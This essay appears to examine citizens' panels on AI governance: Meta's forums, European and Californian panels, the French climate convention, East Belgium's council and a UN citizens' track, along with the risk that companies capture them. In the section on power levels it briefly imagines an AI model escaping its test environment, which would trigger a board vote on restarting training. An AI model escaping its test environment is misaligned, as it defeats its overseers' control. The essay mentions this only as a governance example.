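Nearly all the randomly selected panels that have met to discuss AI could only give advice. Like other advisory assemblies, they therefore provide better evidence about whether ordinary people can deliberate and what organisers do with the results than about capture.

### Meta's community forums

The social media company Meta has organised some of the largest randomly selected panels on AI. In October 2023 it asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States what principles should guide how generative AI deals with users, according to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*. Meta sponsored the forum, and the consultancy BIT (the Behavioural Insights Team) designed and ran it with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

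The forum used Deliberative Polling, a method that the lab's director, James Fishkin, developed in the late 1980s. Organisers survey a sample of people, give them briefing materials, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. This measures how opinions changed but does not produce a text that the members wrote together. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate sample for each country and a control group of 1,108 people. If the control group's opinions changed as much as the participants' did, something in the news probably caused the change, not the discussion.

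Participants became somewhat more positive about AI. The share who thought it had a good effect on their lives rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain.

In October 2024, a forum of roughly 1,000 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed how AI agents should interact with users and personalise what they do, according to *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab. In 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum of 503 people in the United States and India. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, one of its questions was where users see the most value in AI agents, which is close to market research.

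Meta says that the 2023 results helped to shape some of the most basic design choices in its AI products. That may be true, but a company can easily overstate a panel's influence. If a panel makes 20 recommendations and the company had already planned eight of them, it can truthfully announce that it is following 40% of the panel's advice without having changed anything. Outsiders could measure the panel's effect only if the company had recorded its plans before the panel met.

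### Panels that governments convened

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty residents, chosen by lot, met over three weekends and told the government what they wanted from European AI policy. Negotiators had already agreed on the main content of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to have much effect on the law's text, but it could still influence how governments applied the law.

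A larger European panel finished in November 2026. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met three times over three months to discuss how to make democracy more resilient, with AI as one of many subjects. They gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the Commission said these would inform its work, which is a very weak commitment.

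Connected by Data, a nonprofit that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data and AI, organised a small People's Panel on AI in the UK in 2023, alongside the government's AI Safety Summit. Over four days, its members watched webcasts from the summit, went to events around it and questioned experts who had attended. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cites the panel as proof that people with no particular experience of AI can produce nuanced recommendations. Davies works for Connected by Data, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the European and Stanford panels also suggest that ordinary people can take part in such discussions.

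### Random selection and open consultation

Organisers often combine a random panel with an open consultation and then describe both as the voice of the public. The European panel, for instance, ran alongside more than 500 local events and a website where anyone could submit proposals.

In May 2026 California opened a survey on the economic effects of AI to all Californians through Engaged California, the state's online deliberation programme. It scheduled video dialogues among a random and representative group for June. Jeffery Marino, who runs the state office in charge, and Micah Weinberg, who helped design the programme, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that participants would weigh choices such as protecting existing jobs or speeding up retraining, then give the state a list of priorities.

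A company could influence the survey much more easily than the random draw. If an AI company got its 5,000 employees in California to fill in the survey, and 20,000 other people responded, the employees would make up 20% of the responses. In a random draw from the state's roughly 30 million adults, they would make up less than 0.02% of the people invited.

Open consultation can still be useful. Before it consulted people about AI, Engaged California asked those affected by the 2025 Los Angeles fires what they needed. More than 900 people took part and compared 19 policy options. Marino and Weinberg write that the resulting plan is influencing building standards and the burial of power lines. Self-selection was less of a problem in this case because the state wanted to hear from the people with the most at stake.

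Davies describes a British example that did not use random selection but had a clearer result than most of the random panels. In 2025 the Department for Education had teachers run classroom discussions about generative AI. The discussions reached more than 1,000 students in six weeks and, he writes, led the government to change its standards for AI in schools. The department probably acted on what it heard because it had asked about standards it could change itself.

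A sample can also be representative without being randomly drawn. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project gathered about 1,000 people to draft principles for an AI model in a project called Collective Constitutional AI, according to Tech Policy Press. The participants roughly matched the American public, but they wrote and rated principles rather than meeting as a panel to hear evidence.

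### How much power the panels held

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale for measuring how much of a decision an organisation has handed over to a democratic process. The scale is inspired by the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The paper calls the organisation that would otherwise decide alone the "unilateral authority".

| Level | What the democratic process does |
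|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the authority, which chooses the question and interprets the answer |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a method fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision that the authority can't veto, as long as it is feasible and within the panel's task |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when a stated condition occurs |
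| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes |

The example board would be at L3 if the company had to obey its votes but could decide when to convene it. It would reach L4 if, whenever a model escaped from its test environment, the question of restarting the training run automatically went to the board.

Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's forums at L1, a low rating, although two of them work at Meta. They think Anthropic's exercise arguably moved from L0 to L1, because the company edited the public's principles, trained a research model on them and later used one clause in training a model it released. If Anthropic had fixed the rules for editing and rejecting principles beforehand, the exercise could have been at L2.

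By the same definitions, the Belgian and European panels were at L1, as is the plan for the Californian dialogues. In each case, the public authority chose the subject and kept the power to decide.

The scale measures only power. Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of a process separately, by whether it is representative, well informed and robust against manipulation, and they warn that making a poor process binding can be risky. An organisation that cares about capture would therefore want to test a panel's defences before moving it up the scale. But a panel at L1 attracts few serious attacks, so its defences don't get much of a test.

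### The French climate convention

The best-known case of a government promising a randomly selected panel more than an advisory role comes from climate policy. In 2019 France drew 150 people by lot and asked them how to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially fair way. President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly as regulations. If he had kept this promise in full, the panel would have come close to L2 on the scale.

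The members finished in June 2020 with 149 proposals. Macron rejected three of them almost immediately, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. The environmental news site Reporterre counted in March 2021 that the government had adopted only about 10% of the proposals unchanged. Ministers gave much higher figures because they included measures they had altered or partly carried out. The members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

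Counting proposals is a crude measure, since one carbon tax could matter more than 30 minor changes to labels and subsidies. A government could score well by adopting all the small proposals and dropping the expensive ones. The count also doesn't distinguish unwise proposals that ministers were right to reject from sensible ones that an industry blocked.

Still, the convention suggests where companies would direct their lobbying. A carmaker or an airline that disliked a proposal could wait until the convention had finished and then lobby the ministers and legislators who would write the law, so it didn't need to win over 76 citizens. Laboratories, which already know how to lobby ministers, would have the same option with an advisory AI panel.

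### The Citizens' Council of East Belgium

The German-speaking community in eastern Belgium, which has about 80,000 people and its own parliament, made random selection permanent in 2019. The system works roughly as follows:

1. A Citizens' Council of 24 people serves for 18 months, with a third of the seats changing every six months. Its members are drawn by lot from people who have already served on a citizens' assembly.
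2. The Council chooses a subject and sets up a separate assembly of 25 to 50 residents, also drawn by lot, to study it.
3. The assembly makes recommendations to the parliament.
4. Politicians must discuss the recommendations with the assembly in public and give reasons for any that they reject.
5. The Council follows what happens afterwards.

This arrangement is hard to place on the scale because the recommendations only inform the parliament, as at L1, but the Council decides when to hold an assembly and what it should discuss, powers that Ovadya and colleagues reserve for L5. In practice, the power to choose the subject may matter more than moving up a level or two. If Meta's participants could have chosen the question, they might have asked whether Meta should release a product at all.

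The permanent Council can also notice when politicians ignore an assembly, a job that nobody has usually had after one-off panels on AI.

The panel's recruitment could slightly favour power-seekers, because people have to accept two invitations before they serve. In the earlier example, power-seekers were 5% of the population and twice as likely as others to come forward, so they made up just under 10% of the pool. If they were also twice as likely to accept a second invitation, their share would rise to 17%. Compulsory service would avoid this, though it seems excessive for a body that can't make law.

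East Belgium is a weak test of resistance to capture because its parliament deals with matters such as schools and care for the elderly, and no company stands to gain billions from its decisions.

### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting, in the same resolution as its scientific panel. The Dialogue has no formal place for randomly selected citizens, and a group of nonprofits and researchers has been trying to add one. Davies and Colom argued for this in *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat* in October 2025, nine months before the first meeting.

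The campaign started properly in March 2026, when more than 50 people joined an opening call, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). Two months later, the group made a submission to the UN asking the organisers to name the questions that most needed public deliberation and to invite assemblies around the world to discuss them before the 2027 meeting. It also wanted affected communities to help check whether governments kept any commitments they made. In the longer term, it hoped for "docking points", fixed places on the official agenda where a global assembly's findings would have to be raised.

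A white paper followed on 6 July, the day the Dialogue opened in Geneva. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) reports that it came with a case book of more than 80 processes in which the public had discussed AI, involving over 200,000 people in more than 95 countries. The case book doesn't require random selection, so these people were not necessarily all chosen by lot.

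In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the summary of the white paper, Davies claims that participation "increases resilience to capture". This is plausible if it means that a company finds it harder to win over a whole population than a few officials. But a collection of cases can support the claim only if it includes panels that resisted capture even though they had power somebody wanted.

The campaigners launched the paper at an official side event, not in the main meeting. The main meeting had more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the chairs saw governments converging. One is a general call for governments, companies and others to work together, but none mentions citizens' assemblies.

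Connected by Data (2026) admitted that at the end of July the campaign had no dedicated budget for its next steps. The campaign was planning a small delivery unit and hoped that hundreds of community assemblies would contribute to the next Dialogue. In September it held workshops online and in the United States to design a toolkit for these assemblies, according to its website, Citizens' Track on AI.

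Most of this work is closer to open consultation than to random selection. *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (Davies, 2026) distinguishes formal citizens' assemblies, longer community assemblies, and community conversations, which last up to three hours and take whoever turns up. A village hall or school can afford to hold a community conversation, but a company could also cheaply fill one with people it chose.

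The Global Citizens' Assembly, a formal global panel, drew 100 people by lot to discuss climate and food before the UN's 2025 climate summit, and they spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject. Patel and Wilson, who help to run the organisation, had planned for it to begin deliberating on AI in early 2026, but in May Davies was still describing AI as a subject it could take up.

The next Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as a meeting of governments with companies, civil society, academics and technical experts. Citizens chosen by lot could still attend through a nonprofit, but only as its guests.

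### Who controlled the panels

Anyone trying to capture these panels would probably have done it through the choice of question, the briefing or the handling of the results, rather than by bribing members.

| Panel | Who chose the question | Who paid or organised | What the members produced | Who could ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forums | Meta, later with other companies | Meta sponsored the 2023 forum; BIT and Stanford ran it | Opinions before and after discussion | The companies |
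| Belgian AI panel | The government | The government | Advice on EU policy | Belgian and EU governments |
| Engaged California dialogues | The state | The state | Priorities for policy, under the plan | The state |
| European panel | The Commission | The Commission | 23 recommendations | The Commission |
| French convention | The government | The government | 149 proposals | President, ministers and parliament |
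| East Belgium | The Citizens' Council | The regional parliament | Recommendations | The parliament, if it gives reasons |

Except in East Belgium, the body that wanted advice also chose the question. This is normal for advice, and Meta could reasonably say it asked about chatbots because it makes them. But the members had no way to change the question from how a chatbot should behave to whether anyone should be able to stop its release.

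The choice of experts is harder to judge from outside. An organiser can give panel members an accurate briefing that still leaves out the strongest objection. Stanford's involvement offers some protection, because its researchers published their findings and have academic reputations to lose. The People's Panel had a simpler protection, since its members could put their own questions to people who had attended the summit.

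Funding is a less visible source of influence. BIT concluded from its work with Meta that such forums are feasible and produce concrete recommendations. It may be right, but it was assessing a service Meta had paid it to provide. Davies and Colom warn of "cooption" when the industry funds public deliberation, and their own campaign now faces a similar problem. Its seed money came from the University of Sheffield, the Swiss foreign ministry, the funder AI Collaborative and PAIRS, a research symposium, but hundreds of assemblies will cost far more. If AI companies offered to pay, the organisers would have to choose between keeping their independence and holding the assemblies.

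None of these panels is known for a bribery scandal, but they didn't hold real power, so their record is no reassurance that panels with power would avoid capture. Even if ten of them had held real power and none had been captured, the true rate of capture could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten would escape capture about 5% of the time (0.74^10).

### Whether companies want advice or legitimacy

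Critics understandably suspect that companies hold these panels mainly to look accountable. Meta's partner, Stanford CDDRL, describes the 2025 forum as putting everyday people "at the center of decisions" about AI agents, but the companies remained free to disregard everything the participants said.

Some supporters openly cite commercial benefits. Kris Rose, who worked on the forums at Meta before moving to IBM, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that involving the public can "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People*, a commentary for the advertising trade on the 2023 results, suggested that if people accept generative AI more readily after talking about it, the industry could benefit from teaching consumers about it through advertising campaigns. Ovadya and colleagues also tell companies that sharing some decisions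 is a much smaller sacrifice than being broken up or losing the public's trust.

A panel run for commercial reasons can still be useful, since a company that wants customers has a reason to learn what they object to. The organisers also have answers to their critics. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the forums as an addition to advice from experts and others, not as a transfer of power. Rose told Democracy Technologies in 2023 that Meta was still working out how to use such input but that "the commitment is very real". The researchers argue in Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* that, without such forums, competition and profit could lead companies to overlook what ordinary people think.

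The results haven't always been good publicity. Only 47.2% of American participants in the 2025 forum thought AI had a positive effect on their lives even after deliberating, down from 54.4% in 2023.

Rose concedes that people treated many early efforts as "nice to have" and kept them away from the main decisions. He thinks public anxiety has since made that harder, and points to newer panels in Snohomish County, Washington, and in Utah. He also cites Taiwan, where Audrey Tang found that trust in the government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as it adopted new ways of consulting the public. Much else changed in Taiwan during those years, so other things may have caused the rise. Trust is also the wrong measure for anyone worried about capture, because a captured panel would be more useful to a company if the public trusted it.

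Meta's Oversight Board shows that a company can choose to give up some control. The board's appointed experts make binding decisions about whether individual posts stay up, which Ovadya and colleagues place at L4, but their opinions on Meta's general policies are only advisory. The representative panels on AI, by contrast, remain at L1.

A company could answer the critics fairly easily by moving one narrow question to L2. For example, it might let a panel write the rules on whether a chatbot may pretend to be human, and promise to adopt them unless it published a specific reason not to within 30 days. If the panel then chose a rule that cost the company money, outsiders would learn more from the company's response than from another forum at L1.
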